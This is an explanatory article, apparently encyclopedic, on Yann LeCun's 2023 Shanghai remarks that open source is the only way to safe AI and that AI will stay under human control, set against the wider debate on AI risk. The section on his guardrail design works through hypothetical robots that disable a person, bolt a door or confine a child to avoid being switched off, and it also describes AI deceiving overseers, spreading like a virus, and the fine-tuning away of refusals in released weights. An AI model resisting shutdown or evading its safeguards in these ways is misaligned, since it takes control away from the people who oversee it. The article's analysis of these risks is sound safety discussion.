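# Yann LeCun's remote appearance at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Shanghai, July 2023

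## What happened in Shanghai, and what is recorded of LeCun's words?

Yann LeCun is a French-born computer scientist whose research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, helped bring about the present era of AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. On 6 July 2023, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, he appeared by video link at the opening ceremony of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. He talked with Yu Kai, the founder of the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, about how AI should develop and who should govern it. The organisers reported afterwards that LeCun had called open source the only way to make AI platforms safe.

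LeCun was by then among the most prominent scientists to reject warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. The Chinese state backed the Shanghai conference, and Elon Musk urged caution about very powerful AI at the same ceremony where LeCun spoke.

### The conference and the two speakers

Shanghai has hosted WAIC every year since 2018. The 2023 edition, the sixth, ran from 6 to 8 July, mainly at the Shanghai Expo Center, under the theme "Intelligent Connectivity, Generating Future". It was both a trade fair and a state occasion. In a press release for a briefing on 29 June, the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) named seven national bodies as co-sponsors, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. The city also promised forums on AI governance and on the ethics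 of science and technology, so LeCun's subject was on the programme before he appeared.

ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and Chinese companies were hurrying to match it. The conference featured more than thirty large language models, the kind of text-predicting system behind ChatGPT. It had over 400 exhibitors and 50,000 square metres of exhibition space, both records for the event, according to the Xinhua report *Record number of companies attend global AI conference in Shanghai* (Li, Zhou and Gong, 2023). The conference has become more politically important since then. Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the ninth edition in July 2026, which is the subject of DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments from a Stanford University project.

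At the time, LeCun was a professor at New York University and Meta's chief AI scientist. He listed both posts in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, his written statement to a United States Senate committee in September 2023, and described himself as a co-founder of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory. He has since left Meta. The biographical note in *Learning Abstractions*, his published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, lists his current position as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

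Yu Kai led deep-learning research at the search company Baidu before founding Horizon Robotics in 2015. Horizon designs chips and software for driver assistance and self-driving cars. LeCun was therefore talking to a fellow engineer whose business depends on AI.

The city had not advertised LeCun. Its June release listed four Turing Award winners among the expected guests: David Patterson, Joseph Sifakis, Manuel Blum and Andrew Chi-Chih Yao. Xu (2023) still counted four in *科技之光点亮世界人工智能大会* ("The light of technology illuminates the World AI Conference"), a preview for the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao* on the morning of the opening. LeCun, also a Turing Award winner, would have been the fifth. The organisers may have counted only people attending in person, or they may have settled his part late.

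LeCun took part in what the organisers described as a dialogue with Yu Kai rather than giving an address in the usual sense. The detail that it took place by video comes from a photo caption in Yicai Global (2023), a Shanghai business news service. The caption has the two men talking "via video link", which leaves open whether Yu Kai was in the hall or also on screen. None of the surviving descriptions gives the conversation's length or makes clear whether the audience watched it live or saw a recording.

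### The argument about risk in spring 2023

The dialogue came three months into a public argument that had divided LeCun from the two men who shared his prize. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories would not agree. Bengio signed, as did Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook. Hinton, who was still working for Google, did not sign. In early May he announced that he had left the company. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, an article on his later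 visit to the conference, reports that he left to speak more freely about the technology's dangers.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research non-profit, followed with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Hinton and Bengio both signed, as did the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Some Chinese scientists signed too, including Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. LeCun signed neither document. The dispute was over existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who worry about it usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most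 intellectual tasks as well as people, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly everything.

### Five reports of the dialogue

The earliest account, Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕* (2023) ("The World AI Conference opens"), is in Chinese. Huanqiu, a news site linked to the state-run *Global Times*, posted it shortly before six in the evening on the day of the ceremony. The organisers' English press release, GlobeNewswire's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference Kicks Off with Five Highlights* (2023), went out on 7 July with a press contact at Donghao Lansheng, the Shanghai exhibition company behind the event. Yicai Global's caption has the same date, as does Stephanie Li's *CBN Friday Special丨WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai, spotlighting homegrown AIGC* (2023), a feature in English and Chinese for the business newspaper *21st Century Business Herald*.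 The last account, China Daily's *Future of AI takes centerstage at WAIC 2023* (2023), appeared on one of the newspaper's regional pages on 19 July.

| Report | On open source | On other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Huanqiu, 6 July (Chinese) | The only route to AI platforms that are safe, directed to good ends and practical | His own new way of meeting the demands of AI ethics and governance |
| GlobeNewswire, 7 July (English) | "The only way to ensure the safety, benevolence, and practicality" of AI platforms | "Innovative approaches" to ethics and governance |
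| Stephanie Li, 7 July (Chinese half) | In the long run, only open source can keep AI safe and good | AGI, the limits of language models, guardrails, regulation, control by a few |
| Yicai Global, 7 July (English) | Nothing | AGI and "future standards" |
| China Daily, 19 July (English) | The "importance" of open platforms for safety and practicality | AI ethics and governance |

These five sources are not all independent. Huanqiu's text and the press release cover most of the same speakers in the same order, and their sentences on LeCun match almost word for word, so both very probably derive from one text from the organisers. The Chinese version appears to be the original. In it, LeCun responds to the challenges of future requirements in AI ethics and governance, whereas the English version refers to challenges "posed by future AI requirements", which makes little sense and looks like a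 mistranslation.

The writer of the *China Daily* page evidently worked from the organisers' material, because the page repeats the press release's wrong name for Andrew Yao's institute. Huanqiu's text describes Yao as president of what other English reports call the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, but the press release and *China Daily* both call it the "Shanghai Institute for Advanced Studies". The milder wording about the importance of open platforms is therefore an editor's paraphrase, made nearly two weeks later, and gives no reason to think that LeCun said something milder.

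The two wordings make very different claims. Almost anyone in the field could agree that open platforms are important for safety, including someone who wants strict licensing of the largest models. But if open source is the only way, then no closed system can be safe, however carefully its owner tests it or a government supervises it. No report from Shanghai records what LeCun meant by open source. Strictly, the term means that anyone may inspect, use and change a system. AI companies often also apply it to open weights, where anyone can download the trained model but may get neither its training data nor full freedom to use it.

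Stephanie Li's feature is the most useful of the five, because it contains much that the organisers left out. The English half does not mention LeCun, whose remarks take up two paragraphs of the Chinese half. In Li's paraphrase, LeCun said bluntly that he dislikes the term AGI. He argued that all intelligence is specialised, including human intelligence, so "general" is the wrong word for it. (Elsewhere he prefers to speak of human-level AI.) He then said that large language models do not understand the physical world, because they learn from text and not from video, and so cannot plan, reason or accomplish goals. He thinks they lack what researchers call a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action, though Li does not use the phrase.

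According to Li, LeCun said that controllable methods and safety guardrails can keep AI systems from deceiving or dominating people, and that strict regulation of AI development will not guarantee safety. He also said that in the long run only open source will keep AI safe and good. Li further reported him as saying that everyone will one day deal with the digital world through an AI assistant, and that it would be unacceptable for a few people to control AI. The Chinese sentence on open source uses the particle *cái*, which here means "only", so Li's version supports the strong wording of the press release and not the later, softer wording. Li's report is better evidence than Huanqiu's agreement with the release, since Li evidently drew on more than the organisers' summary.

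Li's account names neither Yu Kai nor the dialogue, so only context links LeCun's remarks to it. Li put the remarks directly after those of Musk and Yao, both of whom spoke at the opening. The subjects also fit, since Yicai Global's caption mentions AGI and the press release mentions governance and open source. It would be odd if the remarks came from another occasion.

All five reports paraphrase LeCun without quoting a full sentence, and no transcript or recording has surfaced to check them against. LeCun presumably spoke English, in which case Li's sentences were translated into Chinese and then back into English. It would be unwise to rely much on the exact wording of any report.

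Other journalists passed over the dialogue. *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, 2023), a *Shanghai Daily* story that the city republished, covered Musk, Yao and executives from Huawei and Microsoft but not LeCun. She Xiaochen's report for the news site Jiemian, *WAIC 2023* (2023), also left LeCun out, and quoted Musk on the chance of "a negative future". Li Baojie and colleagues at Xinhua concentrated on the size of the event and the growth of the industry. Reporters filing on the first day were mainly interested in Musk. All of these outlets are Chinese, including the ones that publish in English for readers abroad, and each account has at most a few sentences about LeCun.

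### Existential risk and human control

According to later accounts of the conference, LeCun also said that existential risk is not a serious worry and that AI will stay under human control. None of the five reports confirms that he dismissed existential risk in Shanghai, and none connects him with the term or with talk of extinction.

Only Stephanie Li's report supports the claim that LeCun forecast continued human control of AI, and it does so only partly. His remark about guardrails does concern control, since the signatories of the May statement feared an AI that dominated people. But in Li's account, he said that people *can* prevent this if they design the systems properly. A forecast that AI *will* stay under control also requires that developers build the guardrails and that the guardrails work. LeCun may well have said this too, but Li did not report it.

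The word "guardrails" fits a proposal LeCun was making in other talks and papers, which he calls objective-driven AI. A system would choose actions by searching for those whose predicted results best meet a set of objectives. Some of these would be guardrail objectives, built-in penalties or constraints meant to rule out harmful actions. Huanqiu's phrase about LeCun's own new way of meeting the demands of ethics and governance may refer to this design, although neither Huanqiu nor Li names it.

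LeCun also addressed other Chinese audiences that year. On 9 June, according to 品玩's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023), a report from the technology site PingWest, he had spoken at a conference in Beijing about machines that can learn, reason and plan. He also took part in a conversation at a symposium in Hong Kong, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology helped to organise. HKUST (2023) summarised the conversation as follows: human-level AI is years or decades away, robots will not take over the world, and open source is the only option. That summary is closer to the later accounts of Shanghai than anything reporters wrote about Shanghai at the time. Somebody may have confused the two events, since the former Microsoft executive Harry Shum spoke at the WAIC opening and shared the Hong Kong stage with LeCun. It is just as possible that LeCun made the same points at both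 events and that the reporters in Shanghai left them out because they were focusing on Musk.

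## Why did LeCun expect AI to stay under human control?

Stephanie Li's report covers LeCun's claim about guardrails in a single sentence, but he had explained his reasoning at length a month earlier. On 9 June 2023 he spoke by video to the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, and then took questions from Zhu Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University. The transcript that 徐 posted at PingWest was made from live captions and contains many errors, but the argument is clear enough. Four days later, LeCun made many of the same points to the BBC and other journalists at a Meta press event in Paris.

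LeCun argued that AI as capable as people was years or decades away and would come gradually. In his view, intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and people can switch off a machine that turns out to be unsafe, or decide not to build it. He expected engineers to learn to make such AI safe while inventing it, as they did with jet engines.

LeCun was about to argue in a public debate, against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, that AI is not an existential risk. He told Zhu that his side would accept that the risks exist but would say that careful engineering can easily mitigate them. Moments later, he said that this engineering "will not be easy".

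### Years away, and by degrees

LeCun told the BBC that machines would certainly surpass human intelligence, but not for years and perhaps decades, according to Mogg, in *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*. In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture nine months later, LeCun (2024) laid out the gradual progress he expected, with AI reaching the level of a cat, and then of a dog, before that of a person.

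A long wait gives people time to prepare, but it does not by itself keep AI under control. There is also reason to doubt that machines would improve slowly enough for people to keep up. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Bengio pointed out that a computer that learned as well as a person could copy itself onto many other machines and pool what the copies learned. He concluded that machines that reached human-level learning would soon go well beyond it.

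Ranking AI against animals has another weakness, which LeCun partly noticed. In Beijing he remarked that AI systems could pass law exams while no robot could clear a dinner table. AI evidently does not gain abilities in the order that evolution produced them. A machine might be clumsier than a cat but better than any person at breaking into computers, and its clumsiness would do little to keep it contained.

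### No wish to dominate

LeCun called the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued more fully that intelligence does not create a drive for domination any more than horns do. Hinton saw some merit in this. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) quotes him at the same Beijing conference saying that machines did not evolve and so may lack the aggressive goals of hominids, though he thought this a fairly small advantage.

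Stuart Russell objected that a machine could become dangerous without such a drive. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their Facebook exchange, which followed the 2019 essay. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the chance of a switch-off is p and the coffee is worth 1, the robot can expect a reward of 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is better however small p is, although nobody gave the robot any hatred or survival instinct. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that very different goals give a machine the same reasons to stay switched on and gather resources.

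LeCun replied that the robot's drive to preserve itself would end once it had delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguard terms, and that they could add new terms whenever bad behaviour appeared. If that failed, he argued, a second machine built solely to neutralise the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones. Zador objected that attacking people is risky for a robot because they may retaliate. Russell answered that pressing the button is the best solution in the problem he had defined.

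Russell is right about the mathematics, and LeCun did not really dispute it, but he disputed that anyone would build the robot. Their disagreement is largely about what designers would do. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because the company had corrected it.

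Bengio, who was mediating, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the objectives right, while Russell would not take the remaining risk. LeCun went further at one point, writing that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell countered that climate change was close to an existential threat and nobody had designed it.

### The off switch

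In Paris, LeCun said that even a very advanced system would run in a data centre "with an off switch", and that if people realise something is unsafe, "you just don't build it". *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) gives a longer version, in which LeCun said that people collectively "are not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems that nobody has tested in sandboxes, closed environments where a program can do no outside harm.

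An off switch helps only if people know when to use it. Hinton told the Beijing audience that he worried most about superintelligent systems becoming very good at deceiving people. The switch also has to reach every copy of the system. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) described an AI that spreads across computers like a virus to preserve itself. No AI had done that in 2023, but people were already spreading models beyond their makers' reach. Kahn reports that Meta had tried to restrict its language model LLaMA to selected researchers, but the whole model leaked online. LLaMA did not pose the kind of danger discussed here, but Meta could not have switched off the copies.

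The argument that "you just don't build it" also depends on who is building the AI. Bengio's essay on rogue AIs gives the examples of companies fighting for market share, armed forces preparing for cyberwar, and a person who wants to do mass harm. In his Harvard slides, LeCun answered the last case by saying that the "Good Guys' AI police" would take down the evil AI. Bengio also wanted defensive AI, so the two were closer on this point than their public quarrel suggests. But he warned that nobody yet knew how to build a defensive system that was guaranteed not to go wrong itself.

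### Learning from the turbojet

LeCun compared worrying about safe superintelligence in 2023 to asking an engineer in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He said that turbojets did not yet exist in 1930, and that engineers eventually made them "incredibly reliable and safe" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). The comparison has some merit, because it is hard to design a safety mechanism for a machine when nobody knows how the machine will work.

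However, aviation became safe partly because people survived its failures and learned from them. LeCun made this point himself in 2019, citing early jetliners that lost their wings. Bengio replied that as systems grow more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react. LeCun's argument assumes that no early mistake would be fatal to everyone. He told Zhu that one design mistake would not let AI escape and take over, because developers would have many ways to work on it before release, but he gave no further argument.

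LeCun did not expect to make today's language models safe this way. In Beijing he gave a mathematical reason. Suppose each word a model produces has a probability e of making the answer incorrect. An answer of n words is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, a 100-word answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-word answer has almost none. He concluded that such models are "inherently uncontrollable" and predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use them.

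The calculation holds only if errors are independent and can never be corrected later in the answer. A system that checks and revises its work violates both assumptions. In his conversation with Manyika, published in 2026, LeCun accepted that some systems now produce many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. He called this a very primitive kind of search and no longer counted such systems as pure language models.

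### How objective-driven AI would work

LeCun's alternative was a machine that plans. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the state after each action, and a cost module scores the predicted states, giving worse ones higher scores. The system adjusts the actions and repeats the process until it finds the sequence with the lowest total cost. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, it then carries out the first action in that sequence, much as in the control systems that engineers have used for decades.

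For a plan of n actions, the total that the system tries to make as small as possible is:

J = T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ), where each sₖ₊₁ = M(sₖ, aₖ)

Here s₀ is the present state, aₖ is an action and M is the world model. T is the task objective, which measures how far the final state falls short of the goal. G is the guardrail objective, which applies at every step so that the machine cannot pass through a harmful state to reach a good one. In slides dated 21 July 2023, two weeks after Shanghai, LeCun (2023) defined guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety".

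A language model's good behaviour comes from its training, and a clever prompt may bypass it. In LeCun's design, the machine would check every plan against the guardrail before acting. He told the Beijing audience that this could guarantee safe output, but that nobody had built the full system or proved it would work.

Take a household robot that has to carry a pan of boiling water to the table while a child plays on the kitchen floor. Let the task cost be one point for each second it takes, or 60 points if the pan never arrives. Let the guardrail cost be 1,000 times the predicted chance of scalding someone. With invented figures, the robot might compare these plans:

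| Plan | Task cost | Predicted chance of a scald | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight past the child | 8 | 5% | 50 | 58 |
| Walk round the table | 14 | 0.1% | 1 | 15 |
| Leave the pan on the stove | 60 | 0% | 0 | 60 |

The robot walks round the table, as anyone would want. Without the guardrail it would have gone straight past the child.

### How the guardrail could fail

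Suppose the world model has learned mostly from children who sit still, and predicts a 0.1% chance of a scald on the direct route. That route now totals 9 points, so the robot takes it. The guardrail is still in place and its arithmetic is correct, but it relies on a wrong prediction. Even with a correct prediction, the robot would take the direct route if the designers had multiplied the risk by 100 instead of 1,000, because that route would total 13 points and the detour 14.1.

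The designers may also have left something out. For example, a guardrail against injury does not forbid shutting the child in the pantry and then walking straight across, which might take 12 seconds with no risk of a scald, for a total of 12 points.

The problem with Russell's coffee robot also arises in this kitchen. If there is a 20% chance that a parent will switch the robot off before it arrives, the detour carries an expected penalty of about 24 points, because the pan may never reach the table. Bolting the kitchen door first takes two more seconds but reduces the expected penalty to 17, so the robot bolts the door. LeCun's remedy would be another guardrail, such as a 100-point penalty for blocking a person who wants to reach the switch. That would work here because somebody had anticipated that the robot might bolt the door.

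Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the trouble gets worse as the machine becomes better at planning. A planner searches for whatever scores best, so it will tend to find the places where the scoring is mistaken. LeCun's 2022 design paper, which Byrnes was discussing, had suggested that a machine might feel "good" when it perceives joy in people nearby. Byrnes pointed out that people strapped to beds on a heroin drip might score highest by that measure.

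LeCun was aware of some of this. His Harvard slides list learning the cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems. They also mention planning for the worst case instead of the average case. That would help with the unpredictable child, but a robot that always planned for the worst might be too cautious to take the pan off the stove.

When Zhu asked about a cost module that did not work as specified, LeCun said that designing one would be "a fairly straightforward task" and that developers might have to train some of the costs from human ratings. He compared this to the reward models that companies use to train language models. This is a significant concession because nobody can write a formula that identifies an injured child in camera images, so at least part of the kitchen guardrail would have to be a trained network. Its reliability would depend on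 how well its training carried over to new situations, the same weakness LeCun saw in fine-tuned language models.

He also gave differing answers on whether people should be able to change the guardrails. In the 2019 exchange he insisted that objectives must be updatable so that people could correct mistakes. In the 2022 paper, which Byrnes quotes, he wrote that the hard-wired costs must not be changeable by learning or from outside, or the machine's behaviour might drift. A fixed guardrail prevents tampering but also makes any error permanent. If people can revise it, a capable planner may have a reason to interfere with the revision.

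None of this proves that objective-driven AI would be unsafe. Engineers could inspect and adjust its explicit objectives, and Bengio agreed in 2019 that people have more control over a machine's objectives than over one another's. But LeCun spoke of a guarantee, and the design guarantees only that the outcomes the system predicts will meet the objectives people have managed to specify.

### What has happened since 2023

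LeCun has not become more worried. In May 2026 he called talk of extinction "extremely destructive" because of its effect on teenagers (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). In October he had "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). His view on timing has not changed much either. He said in a lecture that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were "on a good path" to human-level AI (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He told Manyika that even when AI systems do better research than people, "we will still be their boss".

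In 2024, LeCun's slides listed mathematics among the things language models were not good for. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* ("Superintelligence is on its way") that Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI which still cannot drive is an odd sort of superintelligence. That is a fair point about how uneven these systems are, but an AI that cannot drive could still be hard to control.

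His forecast about language models matters more to the argument. In June 2023 he agreed with the people who called them unsafe, and told the journalists in Paris not to worry because the models were "not the future". His forecast that they would disappear runs until mid-2028, but at Brown he complained that the industry had staked hundreds of billions of dollars on them. His view of their safety has since softened. In Beijing he had called them unfixable, but in Seoul in October 2026 he said that developers can fine-tune them to withhold dangerous answers, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* ("Yann LeCun: AI ruling humanity is science fiction").

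LeCun always held that language models lack his safeguards, so misbehaviour by agents built on them is poor evidence against objective-driven AI and better evidence about the people who build and test AI. When agents went rogue in 2026, he blamed leaky sandboxes, according to *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026). He may well be right about the cause, but in 2023 he had offered sandboxes as a reason for confidence. At Brown he warned that almost none of the agents then under discussion could predict the results of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous", but companies are building them anyway.

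## Why did LeCun call open source the only way to safe AI?

LeCun's case for open source is mostly about who should choose an AI system's guardrails and decide who may run it. Huanqiu and the organisers attribute to him a sentence saying that openness is the only way to make AI platforms safe and practical and to direct them to good ends. His remarks about AI assistants and control by a few, in Stephanie Li's report, outline a reason. He made the full argument in other talks and interviews.

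### Who controls the assistants

LeCun expects people to ask AI assistants instead of visiting search engines and social networks. He said in Fast Company Middle East that such a system should be open and transparent because there would be "a lot riding on it". According to HKUST, he predicted in Hong Kong in November 2023 that assistants would hold all human knowledge and culture and become a "shared infrastructure" like the internet. He concluded that the platforms had to be open.

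LeCun worries that whoever owns the AI assistants will decide what everyone reads. In a *New York Times* article of May 2023, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he asked whether people wanted every AI system to belong to "a couple of powerful American companies". He later warned that a few assistants controlling everyone's "digital diet" would endanger democracy, according to Analytics India Magazine's *AI Platforms will Control What Everybody Sees*. He thinks every model is biased, as every newspaper is, and that the remedy is to have many models. Open models make that affordable because a broadcaster or a ministry can adapt one to its own language without paying for the original training.

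This is the best part of his case, but it is about power. It has little bearing on whether a model might deceive the people who run it or help someone write malware, which is what many researchers mean by safety.

Openness may not spread power as widely as LeCun hopes, either. He expects a small number of open platforms to dominate, much as the operating system Linux dominates computing infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. Users could modify those platforms, but someone would have to train them first, and in September 2023 he told senators that only large companies could afford that training at the time.

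### Many testers

LeCun's other argument comes from ordinary software, where outsiders find faults that the makers have missed. In his written statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he pointed out that the internet and all cloud computing services run on open-source programs. He told the hearing that these programs had beaten commercial rivals partly because they were more secure (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2023).

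The comparison works less well for AI models because a programmer can read Linux line by line, but a language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers whose meaning nobody can read that way. LeCun told the senators that the code of Meta's LLaMA model was very simple and that the weights were what mattered. Still, outsiders who download the weights can run experiments that they could not run on a chatbot behind a company's website.

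Repair is the bigger difficulty. People who run web servers want security holes fixed, so they install the patches. If a model turns out to help with fraud, its maker can train a better version, but a fraudster will keep the old one. More testers therefore help with faults that users want fixed, but much less with those that some users want to exploit.

### LLaMA, the senators and Llama 2

When LeCun spoke in Shanghai, Meta was under pressure over whether open-source AI was safe. LLaMA had leaked within days of its release to researchers that February. On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak.

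The senators accepted that openness lets more people find vulnerabilities and that closed AI could entrench the biggest companies, but they complained that Meta had apparently released a powerful model without seriously assessing the risks. For example, they said LLaMA would write a note pretending to be from someone's son who needs money, which ChatGPT would refuse to do. They asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers instead. Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* saw the letter as a danger to open-source AI.

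Meta's leaders were meanwhile arguing every week about whether to open the next model. LeCun recounted in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* that he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, pushed hard for release until Zuckerberg agreed. On 8 July, two days after the Shanghai dialogue, LeCun told a conference in France that open platforms might match closed ones within weeks. Llama 2 came out on 18 July. In Shanghai, LeCun was very probably defending a decision he had fought for inside the company.

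Meta also had commercial reasons. A source told the *Financial Times* that "the goal is to diminish the current dominance of OpenAI," according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to release its AI model for commercial use* (2023). Meta makes most of its money from advertising, as GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* points out, so it gave up less than a company that sells access to its models would have. A free model could win over developers, according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023). Verdict reported that LeCun said that November that sharing AI had "really no commercial downside."

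Harry Shum, who shared the stage with LeCun in Hong Kong, was blunter about the commercial logic. He thought open source was a good thing, but said that, for financial reasons, the leading company would not want to open its models, while the company in second place would struggle over whether to open or compete. Meta in 2023 fits the description of the second-place company well.

LeCun was similarly suspicious of his opponents' motives. He accused the leading AI companies of seeking "regulatory capture", rules that would protect them from competitors, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's AI optimism is overblown*. Both sides' motives matter to anyone relying on a company to keep its models open, though they don't determine whether open models are safe. By 2026, Meta had largely stopped keeping its models open.

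### Was Llama 2 open source?

Robison (2023) reported in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* that Llama 2 was free to download for business and research, but that companies with 700 million or more monthly users had to ask Meta for a licence. Meta also did not release the training data.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected at once. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against any group of users or field of work. The Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* faulted Meta on both counts, because the licence limited some commercial users and a separate policy banned certain uses, including some work on critical infrastructure. The Initiative has since made the same complaint about later Llama licences.

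If only strictly open-source AI can be safe, Llama 2 was not safe. LeCun presumably meant open source in a looser sense. But that also creates a problem, because Meta evidently thought that some restrictions made its model safer. It described its list of forbidden uses, which a strict open-source licence would not have allowed, as part of its work on responsibility.

### Misuse of released weights

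Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Stanford researchers built a chatbot on LLaMA in 2023, and one of them got it to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught. In a private chat, the same researcher compared releasing the technology to leaving "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store". Stanford took its chatbot offline, but that didn't remove the copies of LLaMA people had already downloaded.

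Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology policy and testified beside LeCun in September, preferred OpenAI's arrangement, in which customers sent requests to a model on the company's computers and OpenAI could set and enforce rules. Ding thought open source was better suited to basic infrastructure, such as internet protocols, than to specific powerful models.

LeCun answered that open language models had existed for three years and that "the harm has not materialized so far". He was speaking only of language models, and the senators' letter had already described how people used Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, to make pornographic fakes of real people. A good record with weak models is also limited evidence that stronger ones will be safe.

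He also described how carefully Meta had prepared Llama 2. The company removed the most toxic material from the training data, and a separate team spent thousands of hours trying to provoke bad responses so that engineers could correct them. After the release, outsiders reported further weaknesses. The work was sensible, but Meta did much of it in private before anyone could download the model, so it is weak evidence that only openness makes AI safe.

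Much of that work is also easy to undo. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of good answers. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it again on examples of bad answers. With Llama 2, a malicious user did not need to do this. According to its announcement, Meta (2023) released the underlying pretrained model along with the fine-tuned versions that its testers had tried to break.

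LeCun's proposed machines would have the same weakness. Someone with an open copy could set the guardrail cost to zero without making the planner any less capable. LeCun would presumably rely on better-intentioned people to deal with the result using defensive AI.

Released weights also make misuse cheaper. The *Times* reported that training a model like LLaMA took hundreds of specialised chips and tens of millions of dollars, while running it costs a fraction of that. LeCun replied that spreading harmful text is harder than making it, because social networks can stop it from spreading. In July 2023 he recommended an article quoting the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who said that bad actors struggle to distribute misinformation and persuade people, and that AI had not made either easier (Upcarta's *Why Meta is giving away its extremely powerful AI model* (2023) reproduces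 the post).

That is a reasonable answer about propaganda, but it does not work for the senators' example of a letter from someone pretending to be a son, which only has to reach one frightened parent. It also does not help against malware, which does damage without persuading anyone.

### From "helpful" to "only"

A few cases where outside testers improve a model or competition weakens a monopoly would be enough to show that openness helps safety. To show that openness is the only way to safe AI, LeCun would have to rule out every alternative, including a closed model that independent inspectors can examine, or one that a company opens gradually as tests show it to be harmless. He did not do this in any of his 2023 talks.

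LeCun did not always hold the strong version of this view. In his written statement to the Senate, he said that openness "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced" and that proprietary models also have a role. At the end of October, Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that he called openness the best way to develop AI safely. A few weeks later in Hong Kong, he again called it "the only option".

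These statements are consistent if LeCun meant that open source was the only way to make AI platforms safe. He told the senators that companies would build closed commercial products on top of common open platforms, as they do on the internet, and Huanqiu's sentence from Shanghai also refers to AI platforms. On that reading, he was not condemning every closed product. But most of the dangerous abilities would be in the shared platform, which he wanted to open.

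### Why the claim suited Shanghai

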